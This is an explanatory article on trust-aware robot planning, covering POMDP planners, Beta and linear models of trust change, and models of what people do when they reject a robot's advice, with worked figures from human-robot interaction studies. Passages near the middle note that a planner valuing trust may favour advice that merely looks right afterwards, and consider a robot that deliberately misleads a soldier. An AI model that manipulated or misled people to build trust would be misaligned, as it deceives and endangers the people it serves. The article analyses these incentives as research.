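# Trust-aware robot planning: how the assumed link between trust and behaviour changes what a robot does to people

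## What does a robot need to know about a person's trust before it can plan with it?

In trust-aware planning, a method from human-robot interaction research, a robot keeps an estimate of how much its human partner trusts it. It uses that estimate to predict what the partner will do next and how its own actions will raise or lower that trust. Researchers have built such planners for robot arms, automated cars and robots that only give advice. In all of these, the person can ignore or overrule the robot, so the result of the robot's action depends partly on what the person decides.

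The effect of a robot's advice depends on whether the person follows it. In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) describe a mission in which a soldier and a robot scout search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scans each building for gunmen and chemicals and declares it safe or unsafe. The soldier then decides whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear takes about 30 seconds to put on and as long to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it is fatal and sends the team back to the start. In the formal model of the mission, the robot's declaration changes the soldier's health only with some probability, because the soldier may not follow it.

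Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated the scenario with a weight of 1 for harm to the soldier and 0.2 for lost time. The totals below apply those weights. Both these totals and the sums that follow are calculated from the published figures, and Guo and colleagues do not report them.

| | Gear on | Gear off |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | harm 1, time 300, total cost 61 | harm 100, time 50, total cost 110 |
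| No threat | harm 0, time 250, total cost 50 | harm 0, time 30, total cost 6 |

With these values, the gear is worth wearing once the chance of a threat passes about 47 per cent. Suppose the robot's scan indicates a 90 per cent chance. The expected loss is then 59.9 with the gear on and 99.6 with it off, so a robot that could dress the soldier itself would put the gear on. A robot that can only give advice must also account for the soldier's response. If the soldier follows advice 70 per cent of the time, the expected loss from recommending the gear is 0.7 × 59.9, plus 0.3 times the expected loss from whatever the soldier does otherwise. The total is 71.8 if the soldier always leaves the gear off after rejecting this advice, and 65.9 if the soldier tosses a coin instead. The robot's sensors can't measure what the soldier would do after rejecting advice, so that has to come from a model of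 the person.

### Trust is an attitude, and following is a behaviour

Guo and colleagues take their definition of trust from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people come to rely on machines. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Other researchers had defined it as an intention (willingness to be vulnerable to someone else) or a behaviour (the act of relying on them). Lee and See separate attitude, intention and behaviour using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because doing so isn't worth the effort. The operator's workload and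 confidence in their own skill also affect the decision.

Trust and compliance were only loosely connected in an online experiment on the gear scenario, which Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) ran with six versions of the robot and reported in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*. They analysed data from 140 participants, measuring trust with a questionnaire on a scale of 1 to 7 and compliance as the percentage of decisions that matched the robot's advice. The two correlated at 0.43. Squaring that figure, which the paper does not do, shows that differences in trust account for under a fifth of the variation in compliance.

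Some robots in the experiment also explained their advice, either with a confidence level or with their sensor readings. Average trust rose from 5.37 without an explanation to 6.17 and 6.29 with one. Compliance rose from 83.9 per cent to 86.0 and 86.4, which was not a statistically significant difference. Among people whose robot had a faulty camera, the explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 71.9 per cent to 91.9 with confidence levels and 87.0 with sensor readings. Wang and colleagues think that these participants were working out when to believe the robot, which would explain how trust could rise without much more compliance. Even when the robot was always right, compliance was only 91.6 per cent. That figure probably overstates the robot's influence, since a participant who had already decided to wear the gear counts as compliant if the robot agrees.

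Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the published correlations between trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that across people the average was quite low. This makes it hard to predict someone's behaviour from a trust score alone, but it does not rule out trust-aware planning. A planner follows one person over time, and that person may well rely on the robot more as their own trust grows, even if another person with the same score behaves quite differently.

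### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, named ways the use of automation can go wrong long before robots planned around trust. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect or underuse of it "disuse". False alarms are a common cause of disuse, because people stop attending to a warning that repeatedly sounds when nothing is wrong. They also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who work with it.

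Lee and See give two examples of misuse. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control before it crashed the aircraft. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew relied on a faulty navigation system. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit of automation.

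Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is called overtrust and can lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of them is called distrust and can lead to disuse. Lee and See separately define resolution as how finely trust responds to differences in capability. Someone who trusts a poor robot almost as much as an excellent one has poor resolution, and raising or lowering their trust in both robots by the same amount will not calibrate it for both.

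It follows that a planner should not simply push trust as high as it will go. A soldier who always obeys a robot with a faulty camera will sooner or later walk unprotected into a room with a gunman in it. (The word disuse has a narrower sense in the planning literature. A "disuse model" there describes a person who, when not following the robot, acts on their own judgement, whether or not rejecting the robot was a mistake.)

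### The parts of a trust-aware planner

Guo and colleagues divide a trust-aware planner into three parts. A trust dynamics model describes how trust changes after each interaction, and a trust-behaviour model gives the probability of each human action at a given level of trust. A decision procedure uses both models to choose what the robot does.

Planners differ in how much they model about a person's trust. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) describes an automated car that signals to human drivers through its movements and treats their trust as fixed. The car can take account of a driver's doubts, but its planning ignores the possibility of making them worse. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) presents a controller for repeated lane merging that tracks slow changes in how a driver sees the car and balances lasting influence over the driver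 against the driver's trust.

Most of this research uses the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for planning step by step when part of the situation is hidden. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) gives the standard definitions. The state is whatever about the situation matters for the task. At each step the robot takes an action, which brings a reward (a number, negative if the step is undesirable) and may change the state. The robot cannot see the whole state and gets only observations that give some information about it. It therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and revises it after every observation. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each belief.

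In Guo and colleagues' simulation of the gear mission, the hidden state is the soldier's trust, a number between 0 and 1. The robot can recommend either using the gear or going without it. Its reward is the negative of the penalty for harm and time. The robot represents its belief about trust as two running totals, one of the soldier's good experiences with it and one of the bad.

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) note that a person's next decision could depend on the whole history of the interaction, which grows with every step and soon makes planning extremely difficult. They use a single trust number as a compact stand-in for that history. This makes planning much easier, but the planner must then assume that two people who reached the same level of trust by different routes will behave alike.

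A good policy looks past the next step, and for this the planner needs two more ideas. Discounting shrinks rewards that lie further ahead. Guo and colleagues multiply by 0.9 for each site the robot looks forward, so that over a mission of 15 sites a cost at the last one weighs about 23 per cent as much as the same cost at the first (again a sum from their settings). The value of a belief is the total discounted reward that the robot can expect if it starts from that belief and acts as well as possible from then on. The Bellman equation ties the value at one step to the value at the next:

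$$V_t(b) = \max_a \Big[\, R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\, V_{t-1}(b') \Big]$$

With *t* decisions left and a belief *b*, the robot looks for the action *a* that maximises the immediate reward it expects, *R(b,a)*, plus the expected future value, discounted by *γ*. The robot cannot tell in advance which observation *o* will follow the action, so it works out the value of its revised belief *b′* after each possible observation and averages these values, weighted by the observations' probabilities *P*. When one decision remains, there is no future value to add, so the best action is the one with the highest expected immediate reward. The planner starts there and works backwards to the beginning of the mission. The optimal policy takes the maximising action every time.

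In this equation, the gear planner's trust dynamics model sits in *b′*, since it predicts the soldier's trust after the advice turns out right or wrong. The trust-behaviour model sits in *R(b,a)*, because the expected cost of a recommendation depends on what the soldier does on hearing it. The search for the maximum is the decision procedure. Some planners use a different goal. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) drops the reward and looks for the policy most likely to satisfy a list of conditions. In its example, an automated car must visit certain road junctions in order without letting the driver's trust fall below 2 on a seven-point scale.

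### Advising and being supervised

The gear mission is an example of the recommender setting, where the robot advises and the person acts. In the supervisor setting, the robot acts and the person may step in. Chen and colleagues study a robot arm that clears bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table while a person watches and can take over any object the arm reaches for. Yu and colleagues study a car whose driver can take the wheel when it approaches a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), the robot can also ask for assistance instead of trying to collect an object alone. In that experiment, most participants were more likely to intervene when their trust was low, particularly on complex tasks, and a policy that took trust into account outperformed the best policy that ignored it.

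The settings differ in how clearly distrust predicts what a person will do. A supervisor who does not trust the robot arm picks up the glass. A soldier who does not trust the robot's advice might study the building and decide alone, or might take the advice as a sign that the opposite is true. In the recommender setting, the designer therefore has to assume how a distrustful person will respond.

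They can also differ in what the person and the robot learn. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a person either lets a robot make a delivery or does it by hand. Someone who delivers by hand gets no evidence of how the robot would have done. In Guo and colleagues' task, the soldier always finds out whether there was a threat, and so can judge the robot's advice even after ignoring it. Chen and colleagues' robot infers trust from whether the person intervenes. It uses the same trust-behaviour model to predict actions from trust and to infer trust from actions, so an error in the model would distort both. Guo and colleagues' planner updates its estimate of trust only from whether the advice matched the threat, not from what the soldier did with it.

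That last feature makes the gear mission useful for testing how the trust-behaviour model affects the robot's best policy. A designer can keep the town, the costs and the trust dynamics the same and change only that model, which is the rule for what a doubtful soldier does.

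## How is a person's changing trust put into a model?

The gear mission's planner estimates trust with a rule simple enough to work out by hand. The rule belongs to a line of models that began with studies of plant operators. In 1992 Lee and Moray proposed a time-series model that computes an operator's trust from their trust a moment earlier, how well the task is going, and whether the automation has just failed. Each value depends on the one before it, so the modelled trust has some inertia. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* describes experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant in which real operators showed inertia too, with the effect of a fault on their trust spreading over several trials.

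Lee and Moray's model describes an average operator, but *OPTIMo* (Xu and Dudek, 2015) models each person separately. It treats trust as a hidden variable and estimates it from the robot's performance and the supervisor's behaviour, such as taking over the controls. The estimate changes in real time, which a robot needs in order to act on it (Xu, 2016, *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*).

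The later models that matter most for planning are the linear Gaussian model in Chen and colleagues' table-clearing robot and the Beta model that Guo and colleagues used for the gear mission.

### A straight line for each outcome

Chen and colleagues learned their model from 222 people who watched videos of the robot arm at work and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7 after each object. For every object there are three possible outcomes: the robot moves it, the robot fails, or the person takes over. Each combination of object and outcome has its own straight line, which relates trust afterwards to trust before:

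$$\theta_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(a_e\,\theta_t + c_e,\ \sigma_e)$$

Here *θ<sub>t</sub>* is the person's trust before outcome *e*, and the slope *a<sub>e</sub>* and intercept *c<sub>e</sub>* give the expected trust afterwards. People who start from the same level don't all react alike, so the model predicts a bell curve of width *σ<sub>e</sub>* around that expected value. If a success had a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 1.4 (invented numbers), someone at 3 would rise to 3.8 on average, while someone at 6 would rise only to 6.2. In the lines that Chen and colleagues fitted, successes likewise generally raised trust most when it was low, and failures lowered it most when it was high. When the person took over, trust stayed level or fell slightly.

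The line for a given outcome stays the same however long the person and the robot have worked together, so a tenth success moves someone whose trust is at 4 as far as a first success would. Among Chen and colleagues' participants, though, the same success raised average trust more if it came early, most clearly in the sessions with a real robot. The linear model can reproduce part of that pattern, since trust also tends to be lower early on. But it can't represent a person whose trust changes less because they have seen enough of the robot to make up their mind.

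### Two running totals

The Beta model does keep track of how much the person has seen. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust after task *i* as a draw from a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers:

$$t_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_i,\beta_i), \qquad \hat t_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i+\beta_i}$$

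The first number, *α*, is the person's running total of good experience with the robot, and *β* is the total of bad experience. Predicted trust is the mean of the curve, *α*/(*α* + *β*). The curve narrows as the totals grow. Beta(2, 1) and Beta(100, 50) both have a mean of 0.67, but their standard deviations are 0.24 and 0.04.

Each success adds a fixed amount *w<sub>s</sub>* to the good total, and each failure adds *w<sub>f</sub>* to the bad one:

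$$(\alpha_i,\beta_i)=\begin{cases}(\alpha_{i-1}+w_s,\ \beta_{i-1}) & \text{after a success}\\(\alpha_{i-1},\ \beta_{i-1}+w_f) & \text{after a failure}\end{cases}$$

(The 2021 preprint by Guo and colleagues has these two cases the wrong way round, so that correct advice would lower trust. The rest of their paper treats a larger *α* as higher trust, and later work uses the order above.)

In the gear simulation, *w<sub>s</sub>* is 10 and *w<sub>f</sub>* is 20. At one of the starting points, (100, 50), trust is 0.67. A success raises it to 110/160, or 0.69, and a failure lowers it to 100/170, or 0.59. The table applies the same rule to other starting points. Its values and the other worked figures for this rule below are calculated from the published settings and do not appear in the papers.

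| Good total, bad total | Trust now | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 100, 50 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 1000, 500 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 50, 100 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Guo and Yang chose this form because it reproduces three findings about people. Trust depends on what it was a moment ago, bad experiences usually move it more than good ones (negativity bias), and it settles down with repeated use. The rule meets the first condition by construction, since it only ever adds to the existing totals. For the other two, it helps to write out the size of each change, with *D* standing for *α* + *β*:

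$$\text{gain}=\frac{w_s\,\beta}{D\,(D+w_s)}, \qquad \text{loss}=\frac{w_f\,\alpha}{D\,(D+w_f)}$$

From (100, 50), a failure lowers trust nearly four times as much as a success raises it, and the robot needs four successes in a row to recover from one failure. The larger weight on failures is only part of the reason. The loss is also proportional to the good total, and the gain is proportional to the bad total, so a person with high trust has more to lose. For the same reason, negativity bias disappears when trust is low. With these weights and totals that add up to 150, a failure moves trust more than a success only when trust is above about 0.35. A soldier who starts at (50, 100) gains slightly more trust from a success (0.042) than they lose from a failure (0.039).

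Trust stabilises because *D*, which is in the denominator of both changes, grows with every task. At (1000, 500) a failure lowers trust by less than 0.01, compared with 0.27 at (20, 10). A planner that uses the Beta model therefore has an incentive to make any change to a person's trust early, because the same behaviour will barely affect it later.

If the robot is right with a constant probability *r*, Guo and Yang show that trust converges to

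$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s+(1-r)\,w_f}$$

With weights of 10 for successes and 20 for failures, trust settles at 0.82 for a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time, 0.67 for one that is right 80 per cent of the time, and 0.54 for one that is right 70 per cent of the time. All three levels are below the robot's reliability, *r*. The formula gives exactly *r* only when the two weights are equal, or when the robot never fails or never succeeds. If calibrated trust means trust equal to reliability, a person in this model who counts failures double will keep undertrusting an imperfect robot however long they work with it.

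Trust can still rise over a whole mission when each failure carries a heavier penalty. From (100, 50), nine successes and one failure raise it to 0.73. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, similarly reports that a larger loss per failure did not produce larger overall losses in a simulation with several kinds of team. That paper gives two different sizes for the meta-analysis it uses to check its results, so its exact figures deserve caution.

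### What counts as a success

The update rule needs each piece of advice to be classed as a success or a failure. In the gear mission, advice succeeds if it was right about the threat. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) judge advice by reward instead in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*. In their mission, a drone advises a soldier whether to send an armoured robotic vehicle into a house first. Sending the vehicle is safe but slow. The advice succeeds if following it would have earned more reward at that house than rejecting it, given the designers' weights for health and time.

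For the gear mission, the two measures agree under the published penalties, because wearing the gear carries the lower penalty whenever there is a threat and the higher one whenever there isn't. The measures can disagree when people weigh health and time differently. For a soldier who gives lost time a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the penalty when there is a threat is 151 with the gear and 125 without it, so by their own values the gear is never worth the delay. If the robot correctly warns this soldier of a gunman, a planner that scores accuracy predicts that trust will rise from 0.67 to 0.69. But if the soldier judges the advice by the penalty they would incur by following it, trust falls to 0.59. The planner will then keep giving advice that it predicts will build trust, while the soldier's trust keeps falling. Bhat and colleagues did not fit separate values for each person, but they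 suggest learning a teammate's preferences from their choices.

Both measures are also based on how the advice turned out, so good advice can leave trust lower than bad advice would. A cautious soldier who gives time a weight of only 0.05 should wear the gear whenever the chance of a threat is above about 11 per cent. At 30 per cent, wearing it has an expected cost of 13.6, against 31.8 for going without. But seven times in ten there will be no threat, and the advice to wear the gear will count as a failure. Starting from (100, 50), advising the soldier to wear the gear leaves expected trust at 0.62, while advising the soldier to go without leaves it at 0.66.

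A planner that values future trust has some reason to give the advice that will probably look right afterwards, even if its expected outcome is worse. How much this affects its advice depends on how useful the extra trust would be later in the mission. The effect would be weaker if soldiers judged advice by the information available to the robot at the time, but to do that they would need the robot to tell them its estimate of how likely a threat was.

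### How well the Beta model predicts people

To use the model on a real person, a robot needs the two starting totals and the two weights. Guo and Yang choose the values that best explain the trust the person has reported so far, while favouring values that were common among earlier participants. They fit the values again whenever the person gives a new rating.

Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. The drones' alerts were 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, Guo and Yang learned typical values from the other 38, fitted the model to that person's first ten ratings, and then gave it only one rating in every ten. The model's average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, measured as root mean square error, which penalises large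 misses more than small ones. The error was 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. But Guo and Yang had adapted both of these models to use only the robot's performance, so OPTIMo lacked the human interventions it was designed to learn from.

Bhat and colleagues tested the Beta model on 45 people. Each person searched 100 houses with the drone's advice and reported their trust on a slider after every house. The model was fitted to the first 20 ratings and then updated after every fifth house. Its error was 0.127, or about 13 points on a 100-point slider. This was much larger than in the earlier test, although the model received ratings more often. The tasks and the measures of success both differed between the tests, so it isn't clear which explains the larger error.

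These errors are for a model that keeps receiving new ratings. When Guo and Yang supplied a rating every second trial, the error fell to 0.059, and with one every 25 trials it rose to 0.085. A soldier may not have time to rate anything during a search. Neither paper compares the Beta model with the simplest forecast, that trust will stay at the person's last rating. Since most people's trust eventually settles, that forecast might do quite well, and without that comparison it is impossible to tell how much the update rule itself contributes.

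### Three types of people, and perhaps more

Some participants' trust was much harder to predict than others'. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three groups by prediction error and average trust. *Bayesian decision makers* adjust their trust to the robot's performance and gradually settle. *Oscillators* have trust that swings up and down throughout. *Disbelievers* report low trust almost regardless of what the robot does. Bhat and colleagues found the same three groups with the same method.

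Prediction error is one of the two quantities used to sort people into groups, so the model's good fit to Bayesian decision makers is expected. An oscillator is, more or less by definition, someone the model predicts poorly. The groups still matter for planning, because a robot that makes an extra effort to gain a disbeliever's trust may achieve nothing, and its predictions for an oscillator may be too poor to plan with.

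Bhat and colleagues also looked for traits that would identify a person's type in advance. Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than both other groups and were less extroverted than oscillators. Oscillators finished the task more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers. The study divided 45 people into three groups and compared many traits, so these differences need further testing before a robot uses them to sort people.

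More recent work casts doubt on whether negativity bias is the norm. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted a linear model with switching coefficients to data from 51 people supervising an autonomous robot. It classed 59.2 per cent of them as "ambivalent" towards performance, 32.6 per cent as pessimistic and 8.2 per cent as optimistic, and concluded that both symmetric and asymmetric reactions exist. Guo and Yang, by contrast, found a larger weight on failure in most of their participants. The Beta model can represent people who react evenly, because each person has their own *w<sub>s</sub>* and *w<sub>f</sub>*, but giving everyone weights of 10 and 20, as the gear simulation does, looks doubtful.

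### What moves trust besides success and failure

In the Beta model, only the outcome of a task changes trust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* also includes the effect of what the robot says. Its model has two levels of trust, high and low, and gives the probability of moving between them after each event. After a failure, a person with high trust kept it with a probability of 0.83 if the robot gave a short explanation, and 0.67 if it apologised and promised to do better. A person with low trust moved to high trust with a probability of 0.21 after a successful delivery, and 0.10 after a failure with a long explanation. People with high trust usually lost it when they chose to make the delivery by hand, even though the robot had neither succeeded nor failed. These estimates come from the pooled data of only 16 people, but a single weight for failure cannot capture the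 differences between the messages.

The Beta distribution is still in use. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for trust calibration, uses one to estimate how likely a person is to accept a system's advice, based on what advice they have accepted and rejected before. It relies on the person's behaviour, whereas Guo and Yang's model relies on the robot's record. This means people have to give fewer ratings, but it again makes trust hard to distinguish from compliance.

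The most important gap concerns what people trust a robot *for*. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 that built a mathematical model of trust and tested it in an experiment. They draw on an influential account that bases trust between people on ability (being good at the task), benevolence (meaning well by the other person) and integrity (keeping to principles the other person accepts). They argue that models meant to predict or influence people have to go beyond static measures of performance and include factors such as how trust is repaired.

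Both planning models treat trust as depending mainly on the robot's ability. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this about the Beta model and call for checking their results with a model that includes benevolence and integrity. Chen and colleagues assume that people will not expect the robot to deceive them deliberately, so trust depends mainly on whether it seems able to do the job. Their questionnaire also focuses mainly on ability, asking how predictable the robot is, how far the person can count on it to do its job, whether it will cope with similar situations in future, and how much the person trusts it overall.

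Treating all bad advice alike may be a reasonable simplification for a robot that always gives the best advice it can. It is a more serious problem when the planner can choose to mislead people. Suppose a soldier with totals of (100, 50) receives bad advice about a building. Trust drops to 0.59 whether a faulty camera was to blame or the robot deliberately misled the soldier. If people lose more trust over a lie than over a mistake, a planner with this model will underestimate how much trust the robot loses when they discover the lie.

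## What does a person do when they do not follow the robot?

A trust dynamics model gives the planner a number, such as 0.67 for a soldier whose running totals are (100, 50). The planner then needs a trust-behaviour model to predict the soldier's behaviour from that number. Guo and colleagues assume that the chance of following the robot never falls as trust rises. In their simulations, they set this chance equal to trust, so a soldier with trust of 0.67 follows two recommendations in three. What the soldier does the rest of the time is a separate assumption, which differs between models.

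### Three rules for a person who gets advice

In the reverse-psychology model, a soldier who doesn't follow the robot does the opposite of what it says. With *t* standing for trust,

$$P(\text{recommended action}) = t, \qquad P(\text{opposite action}) = 1-t$$

Reverse psychology usually means recommending the opposite of what you want. Here it means the reaction that trick relies on, in which a person does the opposite of what the robot recommends. The soldier's own view of the building does not affect this reaction. If the robot recommends the gear, a soldier with trust of 0.2 leaves it off 80 per cent of the time, whether the chance of a gunman is 5 per cent or 95 per cent.

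In the disuse model, a soldier who doesn't follow the robot acts on their own judgement, which may happen to agree with it. If *q* is the chance that the soldier's own judgement picks the recommended action, then

$$P(\text{recommended action}) = t + (1-t)\,q, \qquad P(\text{other action}) = (1-t)(1-q)$$

This soldier goes against the robot only if they set its advice aside and also prefer the other action. The reverse-psychology model is the special case in which *q* is always zero, as if the soldier, judging alone, would always choose the other action.

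Guo and colleagues base the soldier's judgement on an intelligence estimate of the threat at each building, which the team receives before the mission. A soldier acting alone wears the gear with a probability equal to that estimate. So *q* is the estimate itself when the robot recommends the gear, and one minus the estimate when it recommends going without. The estimate is rough. In their first simulation, if the true chance of a threat is 70 per cent, the intelligence estimate has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points and the robot's scan one of 6. (These figures and the other worked examples below come from applying the published formulas and settings, and do not appear in the papers unless the text credits them.)

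Psychologists call this way of choosing probability matching. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives the example of two buttons, one of which pays out on 70 per cent of trials and the other on 30 per cent. Always pressing the better button earns a reward on 70 per cent of trials. Matching, which means pressing the better button 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, earns a reward on only 58 per cent (0.7² + 0.3²). The soldier in Guo and colleagues' disuse model has the same weakness and also ignores the costs. When the chance of a threat is 30 per cent, the expected cost is 53.3 with the gear and 37.2 without it, but the soldier still wears it 30 per cent of the time.

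Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, introduced a version in which the person's judgement depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Their bounded-rationality disuse model keeps the formula above and calculates *q* with a softmax, a rule that gives better options a higher probability without making them certain:

$$q_a = \frac{\exp\!\big(\kappa\,E[R^h(a)]\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\!\big(\kappa\,E[R^h(a')]\big)}$$

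Here *E[R<sup>h</sup>(a)]* is the reward the person expects from action *a*, given how much they care about health and time. The rationality coefficient *κ* sets how strongly differences in reward affect the choice. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) explain in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that the person chooses at random when *κ* is zero and is more likely to choose the better action as *κ* increases.

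The coefficient *κ* has to suit the units of the reward. With the gear mission's penalties, *κ* = 1 would mean that a soldier acting alone almost always picks the better option unless the two are very close. With *κ* = 0.05 and a 30 per cent chance of a threat, the soldier wears the gear 31 per cent of the time, close to the 30 per cent that probability matching gives. The two rules give different predictions when people's values differ. For a cautious soldier who gives lost time a weight of only 0.05, wearing the gear is the better choice at that building, and the softmax predicts that this soldier wears it 71 per cent of the time. Guo and colleagues' rule still predicts 30 per cent, because it uses only the estimated threat.

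In the bounded-rationality model, a person's choices depend on their values, so a robot can also use the model to infer values from choices. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) does this with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The robot keeps a probability for each weight the person might put on health. After each choice, it raises the probability of the weights that made that choice more likely.

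Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities that its soldier is the standard one or the cautious one, and recommends going without the gear at the same building. If the soldier wears it, the probability that this is the cautious soldier rises to 70 per cent. That holds at any level of trust below 1, because the factor (1 − *t*) is the same for both soldiers and cancels out. If the soldier goes without, the probability falls to 36 per cent when trust is 0.2, but only to 48 per cent when trust is 0.8. The robot learns little about a trusting person's values when they agree, since they would probably have agreed anyway. Under the reverse-psychology model, it would learn nothing about the soldier's values from either choice.

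### The models differ most when trust is low

Suppose the intelligence estimate for a building is a 70 per cent chance of a threat. *q* is then 0.7 if the robot recommends the gear and 0.3 if it recommends going without, in both the disuse model of Guo and colleagues and the bounded-rationality version with *κ* = 0.04. The table gives the chance that the soldier takes the recommended action.

| Trust | Reverse psychology | Disuse, *q* = 0.7 | Disuse, *q* = 0.3 |
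|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

The gap between the reverse-psychology and disuse predictions is (1 − *t*)*q*. With *q* = 0.7, it grows from 14 percentage points at trust of 0.8 to 56 points at trust of 0.2. A planner can therefore use the wrong model and still predict most of a trusting soldier's choices, but the choice of model matters a great deal when the soldier is distrustful.

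The table also shows that agreement can be a misleading sign of trust. When trust is 0.2 and *q* = 0.7, the soldier does what the robot recommends 76 per cent of the time, but nearly three-quarters of those choices come from the soldier's own judgement. A robot that assumed the soldier was following it every time they agreed would badly overestimate the soldier's trust.

### A supervisor who weighs the stakes

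In the models above, the chance of following advice depends only on trust. The danger of the building doesn't affect it. Chen and colleagues bring in the stakes, in their model of the table-clearing robot's supervisor, who can either stay put or take over. Trust affects how likely the supervisor thinks the robot is to succeed, and the supervisor weighs that belief against what there is to gain or lose:

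$$b_j = S(\gamma_j\theta+\eta_j), \qquad P(\text{stay put}) = S\big(b_j\,r_j^S+(1-b_j)\,r_j^F\big), \qquad S(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function *S* turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In the first formula, *θ* is trust on the seven-point scale and *b<sub>j</sub>* is the believed chance that the robot will succeed with object *j*. Chen and colleagues fit *γ<sub>j</sub>* and *η<sub>j</sub>* separately for each kind of object, so a person with a given level of trust can be confident that the robot will succeed with a bottle but doubt that it will succeed with a glass. In the second formula, *r<sup>S</sup>* and *r<sup>F</sup>* are the rewards if the supervisor stays put and the robot succeeds or fails. They are 1 and 0 for a bottle, 2 and −4 for the can of fish, and 3 and −9 for the wine glass. Taking over always earns 0, so this is the same softmax as before, with two actions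 and *κ* = 1.

The next table gives the chance that the supervisor stays put, for three levels of belief.

| Believed chance of success | Bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.06 | under 0.01 |

When the supervisor's belief that the robot will succeed falls from 0.8 to 0.5, they become slightly less likely to leave a bottle to it, but almost certain to take over the glass. Leaving the glass to the robot has a positive expected reward only if the believed chance of success is above 75 per cent. The threshold for the can is 67 per cent, and for a bottle any chance of success is enough. Chen and colleagues' participants broadly followed this pattern, letting the robot try bottles even when they trusted it little, but tending to take over the glass unless their trust was higher. The model also fitted their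 choices slightly better than a version in which belief in the robot never changed.

The formula predicts oddly frequent interventions when the stakes are low. A supervisor who is certain that the robot will succeed still takes control in 27 per cent of cases with the bottle, compared with 5 per cent with the glass, because so little depends on the bottle that the two actions have nearly equal values in the softmax. An adjustable rationality coefficient would reduce this effect.

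*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* estimates how likely a person is to let the robot make a delivery, based on whether their trust is high or low and how complex the delivery is. It does not use a formula for the stakes. This avoids assuming that people weigh rewards in any particular way, but it also means the planner cannot predict what they would do if the rewards changed.

### When is it rational to do the opposite?

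Doing the opposite of what the robot says is sometimes a soldier's best choice. Suppose there are two options, one of them right, and the soldier has no information beyond the robot's advice. If trust is the chance *t* that the advice is right, then following it is right with probability *t* and doing the opposite is right with probability 1 − *t*, so doing the opposite is better whenever trust is below 0.5.

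The reverse-psychology model describes a person who follows the robot's advice with probability *t* and otherwise does the opposite. Following is also right with probability *t*, so the person follows and is right with probability *t*². The person does the opposite and is right with probability (1 − *t*)², which makes the total probability of being right *t*² + (1 − *t*)².

| Trust | Always follow | Always do the opposite | Reverse-psychology rule |
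|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The calculation is the same as in the two-button example. A soldier who uses the reverse-psychology rule is matching probabilities, with the robot's advice as one of the buttons. At a trust of 0.2, the rule does far better than always obeying the robot, but the soldier would do better still by always doing the opposite of what it advises.

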